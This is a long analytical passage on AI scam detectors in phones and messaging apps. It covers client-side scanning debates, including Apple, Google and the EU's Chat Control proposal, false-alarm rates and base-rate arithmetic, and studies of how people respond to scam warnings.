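In August 2021, Apple announced a plan for iPhones to check photos bound for iCloud backup against digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. The phones would have reported matches, but Apple never carried out the plan. These fingerprints, called perceptual hashes, stay much the same when someone resizes a picture or saves it in another format, so a phone can recognise a copy without storing the original.

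Apple designed its system to look only for images certified as illegal under international treaty and to hide everything else with cryptography. Users could avoid the search by not backing up their photos to iCloud. Abelson and colleagues said that Apple had used some of the best people in the field and still failed to design a secure and trustworthy system. Users would have no good way to check what was on the list of images or to stop a government from having something added.

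Lomas says Apple abandoned the plan in 2021, after a large backlash, while Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, links to a December 2022 post about the abandonment. Both dates make sense because Apple postponed the plan before dropping it.

Critics can point out that Apple, a company known for its attention to privacy, designed a scanner that would report its own customers. Apple later dropped the reporting system and kept a separate feature that warns children about nude images, so a company can offer warnings without going on to report people. But it took a loud public campaign to get Apple to drop the reporting, and people can't campaign against a plan they haven't heard about.

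### What Google looks for now

The list of scams that Google tries to detect has grown steadily. An early upgrade to Google Messages focused on fake deliveries and job offers, according to Android Central's *Google Messages now has smarter detection to tackle tricky scam messages*. In May 2025, Google's *3 ways Android keeps you and your device safe* added cryptocurrency, toll road and gift card scams, and CyberScoop also listed financial impersonation and fake technical support. By 2026, Google was using a stronger model on some phones to catch romance baiting, in which a scammer courts the victim before asking for money.

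All of these are frauds, and a detector that ignored new frauds would soon be useless. Someone who agreed to a check for gift card scams would probably be glad if it caught fake toll notices too. Adding new frauds isn't the change of purpose Whittaker predicted. But detecting some frauds requires more intrusive judgments. To detect romance baiting, software has to judge whether affectionate messages from a new acquaintance look like part of a scheme, and many people would find that more personal than a check for gift card requests.

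Google Messages now also checks for nudity, not only fraud. Around the time of the early scam upgrade, Google announced that the app would blur nude images, by default for users under 18 and only on request for adults. The feature passes Muffett's test for adults who turn it on, because the software is then working for them. There is no sign that Google's detectors look for talk about abortion, politics or trade unions.

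Google has not changed any detector from opt-in to on by default. Call analysis stayed off by default as it spread to more countries and phones, and message analysis was on from the start. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company that can launch each new feature already switched on never needs to change an old default.

Google may also be discouraging users from refusing protection. *Here's how you'll enable Enhanced Protection in Google Messages* (Gangwar, 2026) reports signs in a beta version that the simple spam protection switch would disappear. *3段階選択。Google メッセージ「強化保護モード」設定【アプリ解析】* (石井, 2026) reports three options in its place: "Enhanced protection", "Standard protection" and "No protection (not recommended)". Users could still refuse all protection, but Google would advise against it.

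### Messages that go to the cloud

Muffett approved of Google's call detector on condition that nothing left the phone. The opt-in Enhanced Protection mode that Google Messages gained in October 2026 doesn't meet that condition. Pogorelec explains that Gemini models in the cloud assess the user's conversations with unknown senders and try to identify a scammer's intent. The older Spam Protection setting already sent some data off the phone, but the new mode goes further by having cloud models judge the conversation itself.

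The new analysis runs on Private AI Compute. Google says this system encrypts the data and processes it in a secure, dedicated space that nobody else, including Google, can see into. Such systems generally rely on hardware that stops a computer's operator from reading a program's memory, and on attestation, in which the server proves to the phone which software it is running before the phone sends anything. If both work, Google can't read the messages even though it runs the machine.

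Processing messages on a sealed computer offers stronger protection than an ordinary privacy policy, because Google would have to defeat its own security to read them. It is weaker than keeping the messages on the phone, because the user has to trust the hardware and software at both ends. The 2021 argument about updates also still applies. A sealed computer can keep Google's staff out, but a new version of the program inside could look for something else or send its findings elsewhere. Independent inspection of every version would make such a change much harder to hide.

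It is unclear whether this mode passes Muffett's test. The user chose the service, it works for her, and she can turn it off. But Muffett also says that a feature must not leak "even one bit" of data to a third party, and it is debatable whether a sealed computer in Google's cloud is a third party or an extension of her phone. Under the capability test from the American wiretap cases, Google would have a stronger position if it really couldn't use the messages for its own purposes. The sender hasn't agreed to any of this. If the mode covers end-to-end encrypted chats, a stranger who messages her will be wrong to assume that only their two phones can read his message.

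Fraud detectors don't seem to report conversations to the authorities. The information LG Uplus shares with the police comes from network connections, not from what people say.

### The European Union's scanning proposal

The European Union is debating both reporting and compulsion, but for child abuse rather than fraud. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order services to search for known and new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse. The proposal, which critics call Chat Control, covered encrypted messages. In Signal's *For a future with privacy, not mass surveillance, Germany must stand firmly* (2025), Whittaker wrote that scanning messages before or after encryption defeats the purpose of encrypting them, because hackers and hostile states could exploit the scanner's access. She said Signal would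 leave the market rather than build such a system.

Supporters of scanning can argue, as supporters of fraud warnings can't, that it isn't paternalistic. A scanner that catches someone sending abuse images prevents harm to a child, so the sender's refusal carries little weight. But warning the sender isn't enough, so the scanner has to report him to somebody. That means it works against the phone's owner if he is guilty and treats him as a possible suspect if he is innocent. A fraud detector only warns its user, and would become a different kind of product if it started reporting him.

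The proposal has weakened since 2022. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages. Opponents quoted by Tsai said that companies would still face indirect pressure to scan "voluntarily". Here "voluntarily" means that the company chooses whether to scan, and its users have no say.

A temporary EU regulation lets companies choose to scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted. It was adopted in July 2026 and runs until 3 April 2028, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo all scan under these rules. Google already searches some private content for child abuse material, separately from its fraud warnings.

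The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent, while the European Parliament wants mandatory searches aimed at suspects and approved by a judge. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) summarises the Council's note on the 29 September talks, in which the presidency said it had no mandate to accept Parliament's model for private messages. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, while others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning.

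According to the longer Chinese version of the anoni.net article *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November shows that at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known and new abuse images and for grooming. Spain's delegate said a Spanish group had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The Commission's representative said legal uncertainty kept some companies from searching throughout the EU. These are serious reasons to want clear rules, but they don't show that scanning everyone would protect more children than targeted searches would.

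By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but that agreement now looks less secure. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) described a leaked proposal from Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, to remove the express protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. On 1 December, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised an open letter against indiscriminate scanning from nearly 600 security and privacy scientists. As of 5 December there was no deal, and the next talks were due on the 8th. If they fail, the temporary rules will continue to apply.

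### Whether fraud warnings led to any of this

Google's fraud detection has changed in two of the ways the critics feared, at least partly. It now looks for more kinds of scam, and users can choose to have their messages analysed in the cloud. But Google has not turned call analysis on by default, fraud detectors do not report conversations to the police, and the EU has not imposed a general duty to scan.

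Fraud warnings are unlikely to have caused the European proposal, given the order of events. Police and intelligence agencies had been lobbying for client-side scanning since 2018, Apple announced its plan in 2021, and the Commission made its proposal in 2022. Google demonstrated call analysis in 2024. The Council has since dropped the explicit duty to scan, and there is no sign that EU negotiators have cited Google's detector as a reason to scan.

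Cloud analysis of messages is different, because it extends Scam Detection and would hardly exist without it. But it has the same purpose and requires a new choice from the user, so it is better described as a more intrusive fraud warning than as function creep. It probably exists because large models can judge a conversation better than those that fit on a phone.

Fraud laws are a more plausible way for fraud warnings to become compulsory, even if no one plans it. Australia's new duty to take reasonable steps against scams could be extended to messaging services. The duty doesn't require anyone to read messages, but if on-device detection becomes cheap and common, a regulator might decide that any responsible messaging company should have it.

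A ban on opt-in detectors would prevent this, but people who want a warning would lose it now because of a misuse that may never happen. Legislators could deal with the misuse more directly by forbidding orders to make a fraud detector search for anything else, requiring a new opt-in for every new purpose, and making companies open each version to outside inspection, as Meta has begun to do with its WhatsApp model. But a later parliament could repeal those rules, and the software would still be on people's phones.

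## How often detectors are wrong and what a false alarm costs

The case for warning people about a call, and especially for cutting it off, depends on how often the alarms are right. A detector can miss a scam or raise a false alarm about a harmless call or message. Companies tend to advertise one accuracy figure that doesn't separate the two mistakes. They rarely mention the base rate, which is the share of examined calls and messages that are scams, though it matters just as much.

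### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose a detector catches 98% of scam calls and flags 1% of harmless ones. If 1 call in 100 is a scam, then 10,000 calls include 100 scams and 9,900 harmless calls. The detector flags 98 of the scams and 99 of the harmless calls, so about half of its 197 alarms are false.

Now suppose that only 1 call in 1,000 is a scam, so the 10,000 calls include 10 scams and 9,990 harmless calls. The detector flags nearly all the scams and about 100 harmless calls, so only about 9% of its alarms are right. The software is as good as before, but there are far fewer scams for it to find and slightly more harmless calls for it to flag by mistake.

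In general, if r is the detector's recall, f is the share of harmless contacts it flags and b is the base rate, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

When scams are rare, precision (the share of alarms that are real scams) depends much more on the false alarm rate, f, than on recall, r. If 1 call in 1,000 is a scam, raising recall from 98% to 100% leaves precision at about 9%. Cutting false alarms from 1% of harmless calls to 0.1% raises precision to about 50%.

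A woman who answers ten calls a week from unknown numbers would get about five false alarms a year from this detector, and one correct alarm about every two years. By the time a scammer calls, she may have learned that the alarm is usually wrong.

A company can improve these odds by filtering out some calls before it analyses them, as Google does when it skips saved contacts. If 1 call in 1,000 were a scam, and the filter removed nine-tenths of the harmless calls and none of the scams, precision would rise from 9% to about 50%. But filtering can also remove scams, because a scammer who courts his victim for three months will probably be in her contacts before he asks for money.

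### Tests on harmless conversations

A detector that warns people during a call has to classify the call before it ends. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, gave five language models, including the now old GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Chinese call transcripts one turn at a time and asked after each turn whether the call was fraud or safe. On real calls from public video sites, at least 94% of the calls that each model flagged were scams. The researchers also tested the models on invented calls, and deliberately included suspicious words in the harmless ones. On these calls, the share of flagged calls that were scams fell to between 70% and 77% for four of the models, and was 94% for the fifth, Doubao.

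Judging from the accuracy and precision figures, about half of the invented calls were scams, so a precision of 0.70 means the model flagged about four in ten of the harmless calls. In one harmless call, about rebooking a flight, a model flagged the conversation when the agent mentioned paying a change fee. When models could read whole transcripts before answering, precision on the invented calls was at least 0.95, so much of the problem came from judging too early.

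Shen and colleagues then let the models answer "uncertain". Precision on the invented calls rose from 0.70 to 0.83 for GLM4 and from 0.70 to 0.85 for ERNIE, but only from 0.76 to 0.77 for GPT-4o. The models also missed more scams, with recall falling from at least 0.98 to between 0.90 and 0.98, and took longer to flag them. In one call, the original system flagged a man posing as a police officer by the sixth utterance. With the "uncertain" option, the system flagged him at the tenth, when he was already asking for identity card details.

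*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell fake officials from real ones. Its scam examples came from 571 Korean cases in which callers posed as prosecutors. An equal number of harmless examples followed a scenario in which a real police officer summons someone for an investigation. In one, a sergeant asks a woman to come to the station on Friday at 10 a.m. and bring her ID. If a false alarm made her hang up, she could miss the appointment.

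This study reports false positives as a share of all conversations, since each model's accuracy, false positives and false negatives add up to about 1, and a model that called every conversation a scam has a false-positive figure of 0.50. Half the conversations were harmless, so the false-positive rate among harmless conversations is twice the reported figure. GPT-4o flagged about 20% of the harmless conversations, Gemini 2.0 Flash 58% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 66%. These models missed almost no scams, but they flagged harmless conversations with the police far too often.

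Further training on these scenarios helped a great deal. The best model, a Korean one with 10.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), flagged about 2% of harmless conversations and missed about 2% of scams. Two much smaller models, which the researchers considered small enough for phones, still flagged about 12% of harmless conversations after training. Keeping the analysis on the phone may therefore mean more false alarms. The 2% figure is also specific to this task, since a model that can tell false prosecutors from real police officers may still misjudge calls about parcels.

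*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) tests a system on a wider range of frauds in text conversations. The system keeps a running summary so it can connect a promise in one message with a request for money much later. On 278 conversations it was 97.8% accurate, catching 126 of 128 scams and wrongly flagging 4 of 150 harmless conversations (2.7%). Most of the scams were real, but 135 of the 150 harmless conversations came from general collections of dialogue and didn't resemble scams.

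Adnan and colleagues therefore wrote 76 more harmless conversations that began the way scams often do. The system flagged five of them, or 6.6%. Two began with a text to a wrong number, and the others involved a relative's request for money, a chat about cryptocurrency and a gift card purchase. It flagged none of the ten bank alerts. The researchers call 6.6% a realistic upper bound for live use, but with so few conversations, the true rate could be as high as 14.5% within their own margin of error.

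The table applies these results to a world in which 1 contact in 1,000 is a scam.

| Test | Harmless conversations flagged | Scams caught | Alarms that would be right at 1 scam in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues: GPT-4, turn by turn, invented calls | About 30% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Kim and colleagues: GPT-4o | About 20% | Nearly all | 0.5% |
| Kim and colleagues: best retrained model | About 2% | About 98% | 5% |
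| Adnan and colleagues: 278 conversations | 2.7% | 98.4% | 4% |
| Adnan and colleagues: 76 scam-like harmless conversations | 6.6% | 98.4%, from the main test | 1.5% |

The last column is too pessimistic for the tests that used deliberately difficult conversations, because most real calls are easier to judge. But it shows that a test's headline figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. In the main test by Adnan and colleagues, 97% of alarms were right, mainly because nearly half of the conversations were scams.

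### What a test set leaves out

Small tests can't show that false alarms are rare enough. If a detector raised no false alarms in 150 harmless conversations, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. To show with 95% confidence that it flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless calls, testers would need to run it on about 30,000 harmless calls without a false alarm.

Test conversations are also tidier than real ones. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that scores calls from their sound, without a transcript, starting after 10 seconds and updating every 2 seconds. Given one scam and one harmless call, it scored the scam higher more than 99% of the time. But the English calls were scripted dialogues read by 47 synthetic voices, and half were scams. They didn't reproduce the effects of driving, a television in the background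 or a badly held phone. Vo and colleagues advise against using the detector to block calls automatically, because of false positives.

Newer models will probably do better than those from 2024, but a larger model may not fix every weakness. *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone* (2026), a test of open-source models on voice phishing, found that models of all sizes were poor at identifying a call's topic and the structure of its dialogue. This weakness could cause false alarms, because an honest debt collector and a fraudster may both demand payment the same day, and a detector needs the rest of the conversation to tell them apart.

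### What carriers report from live use

The South Korean carrier KT has published more about its detector than most companies. Its app gave two levels of alert, "Caution" and "Danger". Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage* reports that KT analysed 1,528 flagged calls from the app's first two months in early 2025 and announced an accuracy of 90.3%. KT admitted that some ordinary billing and payment collection calls had set off false alarms, but Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* noted that KT did not say how many.

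It isn't clear what the 90.3% figure measures. If it is the share of flagged calls that were scams, about 148 of the 1,528 were false alarms. Commsrisk took it as the share of actual scams that the app identified, but that can't be calculated from flagged calls alone because they don't include the scams the app missed. KT confirmed that 392 of the flagged calls, about a quarter, came from numbers on a police blacklist or from people impersonating prosecutors or police. The share of flagged calls that were scams could therefore be anywhere from about 26%, if only those 392 were scams, to about 90%.

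KT's later figures give a rough idea of how common scam calls are. According to Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition*, the company analysed 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025 and estimated that it had prevented losses of 71 billion won. Its earlier estimate of prevented losses matches the 392 confirmed cases multiplied by the average loss of 41 million won. If KT used the same method again, 71 billion won represents about 1,730 scam calls, or 1 in every 8,400 calls analysed. The true rate must be higher, because this count leaves out scams that KT missed or couldn't confirm.

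Even so, scams may be much rarer than 1 call in 1,000. If 1 call in 8,400 were a scam, about 1 in 87 alarms from the detector in the opening example would be correct. For nine in ten of its alarms to be correct, it could flag no more than about 1 in 77,000 harmless calls.

Reports of prevented losses don't help much in estimating error rates. GSMA gives LG Uplus's detector an accuracy of 95%, again without defining accuracy. It also reports that the carrier's check for synthetic voices detected over 5,500 manipulated calls in a month and prevented losses of about 290 billion won. That is about 53 million won per call, more than KT's average loss per case. The estimate seems to count every detected call as a large theft prevented, though some people would have hung up anyway.

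Privacy makes better figures harder to get. Google keeps no audio or transcripts, so its staff can't check whether an alarm was right. They can't rely on the "Not a scam" button either, because a victim who believes the caller will also press it. A company could instead ask volunteers a week or two later what the call had turned out to be. It would also need to ask about some calls that set off no alarm, or it would never learn how many scams it had missed. Bell Canada's report of no confirmed errors likewise doesn't rule out errors that nobody confirmed.

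### Who pays for a false alarm

Hospitals already struggle to reach patients who distrust unknown numbers. Adam Cheriff, who runs clinical operations at Weill Cornell Medicine, says in Consumer Reports' *Why Robocalls Are Even Worse Than You Thought* that specialists' offices repeatedly call referred patients without reaching them. He and his colleagues concluded that some patients mistake the calls for robocalls. EMARKETER's *Spam concerns are making it harder for providers to reach patients* describes a survey in which 66% of American adults said they had ignored an important call because they assumed it was spam. Doctors and other medical providers made 45% of the legitimate calls people missed this way.

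These were people's own mistakes, but wrong labels can add to them. TransUnion's *How Can Healthcare Providers Fight Blocked Calls and Call Spoofing* reports a 2023 survey in which 77% of healthcare providers said that more than 10% of their calls had been mislabelled as spam over six months. The figure may be too high, because the providers were estimating and TransUnion sells services that help businesses get their calls answered. A scam alert during a call may also do less harm than a spam label, which people see before answering, because the patient has heard who is calling and can ring the hospital back.

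Some organisations ask the public to work around the filters. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center asks patients with iPhones to save its numbers, so that the phone's screening of unknown senders doesn't interrupt messages from their care team. It lists separate numbers for appointment reminders, general calls, surveys and several of its sites. A confused patient who has just left hospital may not manage to save them all.

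A false alarm about a real call from a bank can even help a thief. Suppose a bank's fraud team rings a customer because someone is using her stolen card. Her phone warns her of a scam, she hangs up, and the thief keeps spending until she contacts the bank. It would be worth making the warning longer to tell her to ring the number on her card, because that would prevent much of this harm.

False alarms can also damage relationships. One of the harmless conversations that Adnan and colleagues' system flagged was a real request for help from a relative. If a woman's phone labels her nephew a likely scammer while he is asking for rent money, she may refuse him or question him in a way that he resents. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and a company that counts only taps and hang-ups wouldn't find out.

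Frequent false alarms may also make people ignore correct alarms. Shen and colleagues warned that annoyed users might disable the software or stop paying attention to it, and Adnan and colleagues raised the same concern. Neither study measured the effect.

False alarms probably affect some trades more than others. KT's false alarms involved billing and payment collection, and the harmless calls that models misclassified in Shen and colleagues' study involved identity checks, financial details or urgent decisions. Someone who collects overdue rent for a living could set off alarms every day, far more often than a piano teacher.

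There is less evidence about accents and languages. Shen and colleagues used Chinese transcripts and Kim and colleagues used Korean ones, so neither study tested whether a detector misunderstands some speakers' voices. LG Uplus's app turns speech into text before classifying it, so transcription errors could affect the result. A caller with a strong regional accent might trigger more false alarms than a newsreader reading the same script. Companies could test this by having people with different accents read the same harmless scripts, and publish the results for each group.

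False alarms do the most harm when they cut someone off. South Korean police and phone companies run a system called Circuit Breaker, which immediately blocks numbers suspected of phishing. According to Digital Today, the number's holder loses service unless someone objects within seven days. The system had blocked 9,822 numbers on KT's network, and phishing reports to police fell by 25% between two six-week periods, from 10,496 to 7,843. Other things may have contributed to the fall, but it is large enough to take seriously. But a plumber whose number the police block by mistake could lose a week's customers before he discovers the block.

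KT has agreed to share its call alerts with banks, which can then monitor a customer's account or stop withdrawals. A false alarm on a genuine call about an unpaid bill could therefore prevent the customer from paying it.

### When a warning or a block is worth it

These costs don't have to be zero for protection to be worthwhile. For any one contact, let p be the probability that it is a scam and L the loss the user can expect if it is a scam and nobody intervenes. Let e be the share of that loss that an intervention averts, and C the cost of intervening when the contact is harmless. The expected benefit is p·e·L, because intervening helps only if the contact is a scam. The expected cost is (1 − p)·C. It makes sense to intervene when

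p·e·L > (1 − p)·C, or equivalently p > C / (e·L + C).

Suppose, for illustration, that a real threat carries an expected loss L of $2,000, such as a 1 in 15 chance of losing $30,000. Assume also that a warning averts 30% of that loss and that a false alarm costs $1, mostly in wasted attention. The warning is worthwhile when the probability p that the threat is real is above 1/601, or about 0.17%. Under these assumptions, which are not measurements, a warning can be worth giving even if it is wrong 99 times in 100.

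A block averts more of the loss than a warning but does more harm when it is wrong. Suppose it averts 90% of the loss and costs $200 when the contact is harmless. It is then better than doing nothing when p is above 10%. But the phone could warn the user instead. Compared with a warning, a block averts an extra $1,200 of loss if the contact is a scam and costs an extra $199 if it isn't, so it is the better choice only when p is above 199/1,399, or about 14%.

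In the opening example, about 9% of alarms were right when 1 call in 1,000 was a scam. With these inputs, the phone should warn the user but not block the call. In a place where 1 call in 100 was a scam, about half of the same detector's alarms were right, and blocking the call would be better.

A detector's score shouldn't be treated as the probability that a call is a scam without checking. If a company trains a detector on equal numbers of scams and harmless calls, a score of 90% means that nine in ten similar calls in the training data were scams. Where only 1 call in 1,000 is a scam, the same score means a probability of about 0.9%. A phone set to block calls at a score of 90% would be cutting off mostly honest people.

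The $1 cost of a false warning is an average, so it has to include rare, large losses. If one false warning in 1,000 makes someone miss a call worth $10,000 to them, the average cost rises by $10. Warnings are then worthwhile only if more than about 1.8% of them are right. At the base rate suggested by KT's figures, the detector from the opening example would fall short, with only about 1.2% of its alarms right.

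So far, C covers only harmless contacts. But some people would say that blocking a competent person's call wrongs them even if the caller is a fraudster. On that view, blocking does an additional harm, A, whether or not the contact is a scam.

| Inputs | Block beats warning when p is above |
|---|---|
| As above | 14% |
| Expected loss of $30,000 instead of $2,000 | 1.1% |
| Overriding the user costs $300 | 36% |
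| Overriding the user costs $1,200 or more | Never |

In the last row, even certainty that the caller is a fraudster can't justify the block, because overriding the person does at least as much harm as the extra loss the block would prevent. Someone who thinks competent adults have a right to make their own mistakes would reach the same conclusion without measuring that harm.

Supporters of soft paternalism would count A only when the user understands the danger and still wants to continue. If one user in ten understands the danger, and overriding such a person costs $1,200, the average cost is $120 and the block is better than the warning above about 23%.

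The rule also treats each alarm separately, although each false alarm may weaken later warnings. Suppose 100 of 100,000 calls are scams, and a company can choose between two settings. The sensitive setting catches 98 scams and raises 999 false alarms, while the strict one catches 80 and raises 100. If warnings avert 30% of the loss under both settings, then after subtracting the cost of false alarms, the sensitive one saves about $57,800 and the strict one about $47,900. But the sensitive setting produces about six times as many alarms. If people become less attentive as a result and its warnings avert less than 25% of the loss, the strict setting saves more money, even though it misses 18 more scams.

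## Whether warnings change what people do, and how an override should work

A warning's value depends on how many people act on it, but there seems to be no good measurement of this for live scam calls. To measure it, a company would have to know which flagged calls were scams, what each person did next, and what they would have done without the alert. The closest evidence comes from simulated scam calls, staged recordings, mock banking apps and banks' own counts.

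### Fake scam calls to real phones

Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, ran the study that most closely resembled a real scam call. They invited 36 legally blind and 36 sighted American adults to an interview about unsolicited online communication, and asked for their phone numbers to send reminders. The day before each interview, an automated call either offered the person a lower interest rate or threatened legal action over their Social Security number, and told them to press one.

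A third of the participants heard only the scam. Another third first heard a short spoken warning that the call was probably a scam and that they should hang up or be careful. The rest heard a longer warning that also gave a reason, for instance that banks never rush customers into changing an account by phone.

The participants had not agreed beforehand to receive a fake scam call. The researchers explained the deception and asked for consent afterwards, and no one withdrew. Asking first would have spoiled the test, because people who expect a scam listen differently.

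| Before the scam message | People called | Sent to voicemail or declined | Answered and hung up | Pressed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 24 | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Short warning | 24 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Longer warning | 24 | 14 | 8 | 2 |

Both people who pressed one were blind, and neither had been fooled. One did it by accident while using a screen reader. The other wanted to keep the scammer busy so he would have less time for someone more vulnerable.

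Nobody in Sharevski and colleagues' study pressed 1, with or without a warning, so the results can't support their conclusion that the warnings work. Sighted participants can't be compared at all, because none of the 12 in the no-warning group answered the phone. Several people said they hung up because of the warning, which is some evidence that it helped. But the calls were recorded messages, which are much easier to resist than a live caller who can answer questions, and 30 of the 72 participants said that a recorded or artificial voice was a sign of a scam.

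### One warning or a running explanation

Kim and colleagues used a more persuasive script, in which a caller poses as a prosecutor's investigator. They recruited 98 adults aged 20 to 59 and analysed results from 90, with 30 in each of three groups. Everyone heard the same 40 lines in five stages. The caller introduces a made-up case, says the listener is involved, sets up a recorded interview, asks about bank accounts, and announces a summons. After each stage, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the caller was to be a scammer.

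One group got no alerts, and another got a single alert at the fourth stage, when the caller asked about money. The third group got a prediction of the caller's next line at every stage, along with a scam warning, the police logo and an alert tone.

Averaged over all five stages, the single-warning group scored 5.13 and the group without warnings 4.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .339). But three of the five ratings came before the single warning appeared, so the average understates its effect, and the ratings from the later stages are more informative.

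| Average suspicion, 1 to 7 | Stage 3: recorded interview | Stage 4: bank accounts | Stage 5: summons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.13 | 5.23 | 4.43 |
| One warning, at stage 4 | 3.87 | 6.00 | 5.63 |
| Prediction at every stage | 4.63 | 6.27 | 5.73 |

Suspicion differed significantly among the three groups at stages 4 and 5 (p = .039 and .024). People who saw the predictions were the most suspicious, but those who got the single warning scored only 0.27 points lower at stage 4 and 0.10 lower at stage 5. In a simple t-test on the published figures, the single-warning group was also more suspicious than the no-warning group at stage 5 (p ≈ .02), though some caution is warranted because this comparison was chosen after the results were known. The experiment supports a well-timed warning at least as much as it supports a running explanation.

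The study also suggests when to give a warning. Across all three groups, suspicion fell from 5.37 at the first stage to 4.21 at the third, just before the caller asked about bank accounts. His talk of procedure had apparently made him more believable by then.

These results probably overstate how well the warnings work. The researchers had told participants that the caller might be a scammer, so they were suspicious from the start. The researchers also showed only predictions they judged accurate, which a live system couldn't do. No participant heard a genuine investigator, so a warning that made people distrust everyone would have scored just as well. It is also easier to feel suspicious than to hang up on someone who says he can have you arrested.

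### People who disagree with the software

Adnan and colleagues asked 45 people to use their scam detector on 12 written conversations each. It gave 270 scam warnings, and participants chose a safe action after 86.7% of them. Participants disagreed with the warning in 33 cases, but still chose a safe action in 22 of those. In seven they continued the conversation, and in four they weren't sure what to do.

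Disagreement explains only some of the risky choices. Participants continued after 20 warnings, and in 13 of those cases they had agreed that the conversation was a scam. Perhaps they were curious, since they had no money at stake. Even so, convincing people that a conversation is a scam doesn't always make them stop.

The researchers wanted to learn how people respond when the detector is wrong, but their figures don't show this because they sorted responses by whether the participant agreed with the warning, not by whether the warning was correct. Some of the 33 objections may have been to false alarms, and others to correct warnings about real scams. Anyone designing an override would need to know how many of each there were.

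In a separate study, the same researchers asked 100 people to judge 12 conversations without any software. Participants correctly identified 73.5% of the scams but only 49.5% of the harmless conversations, with "not sure" counted as a wrong answer. If people doubt that many harmless conversations without a warning, they may not correct many false alarms.

Reading a conversation is also much easier than taking part in one. The participants could think without anyone talking to them, and none had grown fond of the other person or feared losing their savings. On a live call, more people would probably ignore a correct warning, though some might dismiss a wrong one more quickly because they recognised the caller's voice.

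### Warnings at the moment of payment

Banks have tested warnings on far more people than phone makers have. In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) built a mock banking app in which 8,958 British adults decided whether to pay for a kitchen renovation, a second-hand laptop and an overdue tax bill. One of the three requests was fraudulent, and participants earned rewards for paying the genuine requests and avoiding the fraud.

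The comparison group saw warnings like those that banks already used. Adding messages about the money people could lose and about what others do cut the share who paid the fraudster by 18%. Another version of the app warned people only when a payment looked risky, and gave them prominent buttons to back out, for example by cancelling the payment or saving it for later. Its users were 81% less likely to pay the fraudster.

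Akesson and colleagues thought that an obvious way out helps people who already distrust a request but don't know how to stop, and that postponing weakens the pressure of a fraudster's deadline. Both ideas would apply to phone calls. Google's call alert has an "End call" button, and could also offer "Ring my bank".

The 81% figure is probably too optimistic for calls, though. The fraudulent requests contained written clues that people could study, and nobody was on the line to explain them away. The figure also covers only fraudulent payments, so it doesn't measure how many honest payments the buttons put off. Since people got the buttons and the selective warnings together, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

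Testing the same thing in a real app would be hard. Fraud is such a small share of payments that a trial might need to include many millions of them, and because banks don't detect every fraud, they couldn't be sure of the result.

Banks instead have figures on abandoned payments. According to National Australia Bank (NAB)'s *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments*, customers abandoned payments worth A$48.5 million in November and December 2024 after the bank warned them about a possible scam. By mid-2024, NAB had already counted more than A$100 million in abandoned payments since introducing the alerts in March 2023.

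These were real customers with their own money, so the figures are more realistic than those from any of the experiments. But an abandoned payment isn't necessarily a prevented scam. iTnews' *NAB prompts lead customers to reconsider $50m in payments* explains that the prompts appear when a payment looks out of place for that customer, and are also meant to catch the customer's own mistakes. Some people will have spotted a wrong account number, and others may have dropped an honest purchase or paid later by another route. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have stopped anyway.

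### Whether people tire of warnings

In the mock banking app, the extra messages helped when the fraud was the first of the three payments, but made no significant difference when it was the third. Akesson and colleagues took this as a sign that people had become desensitised. People in the comparison group may also have got better at spotting fraud with practice, which would have narrowed the gap. The version with buttons and selective warnings kept its effect, cutting fraudulent payments by 94% when the fraud came third.

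Many people may not read the warnings. In a British survey commissioned by an anti-fraud vendor and reported by Finextra, only 33% of adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying.

Research on phone labels suggests otherwise. In *I used to live in Florida* (2024), Munyaka, Delgado and colleagues had 27 people install an app that imitated incoming calls for two weeks. One label read "Potential Spam" and was wrong half the time. People answered 13% of calls with this label, compared with 24% of calls with no warning. They didn't become significantly more willing to answer as false alarms accumulated, and if anything became less willing. Eight people answered at least one such call in the first set, and three did in the last. With so few people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

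Munyaka and colleagues also cite research on other kinds of warning. A 2018 study of browser security warnings found that habituation mattered less than small misunderstandings of the situation. A 2019 study of tornado warnings in the southeastern United States found little sign that false alarms made people ignore them. A 2016 study of car warnings found that false alarms made drivers rate warnings that combined sound and pictures as less reliable, but not purely visual ones. This is a small reason to worry about an alert that sounds during a call.

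People who tire of warnings may stop noticing them or stop believing them. Someone who gets five false alarms a year will still notice the sixth, but she may not believe it. If the detector flags 1% of harmless calls, a receptionist who answers 50 unknown callers a day would get about 125 false alarms a year, and she might dismiss them without reading them. Explaining why the phone raised the alarm could help the first woman, but the receptionist mainly needs fewer alarms.

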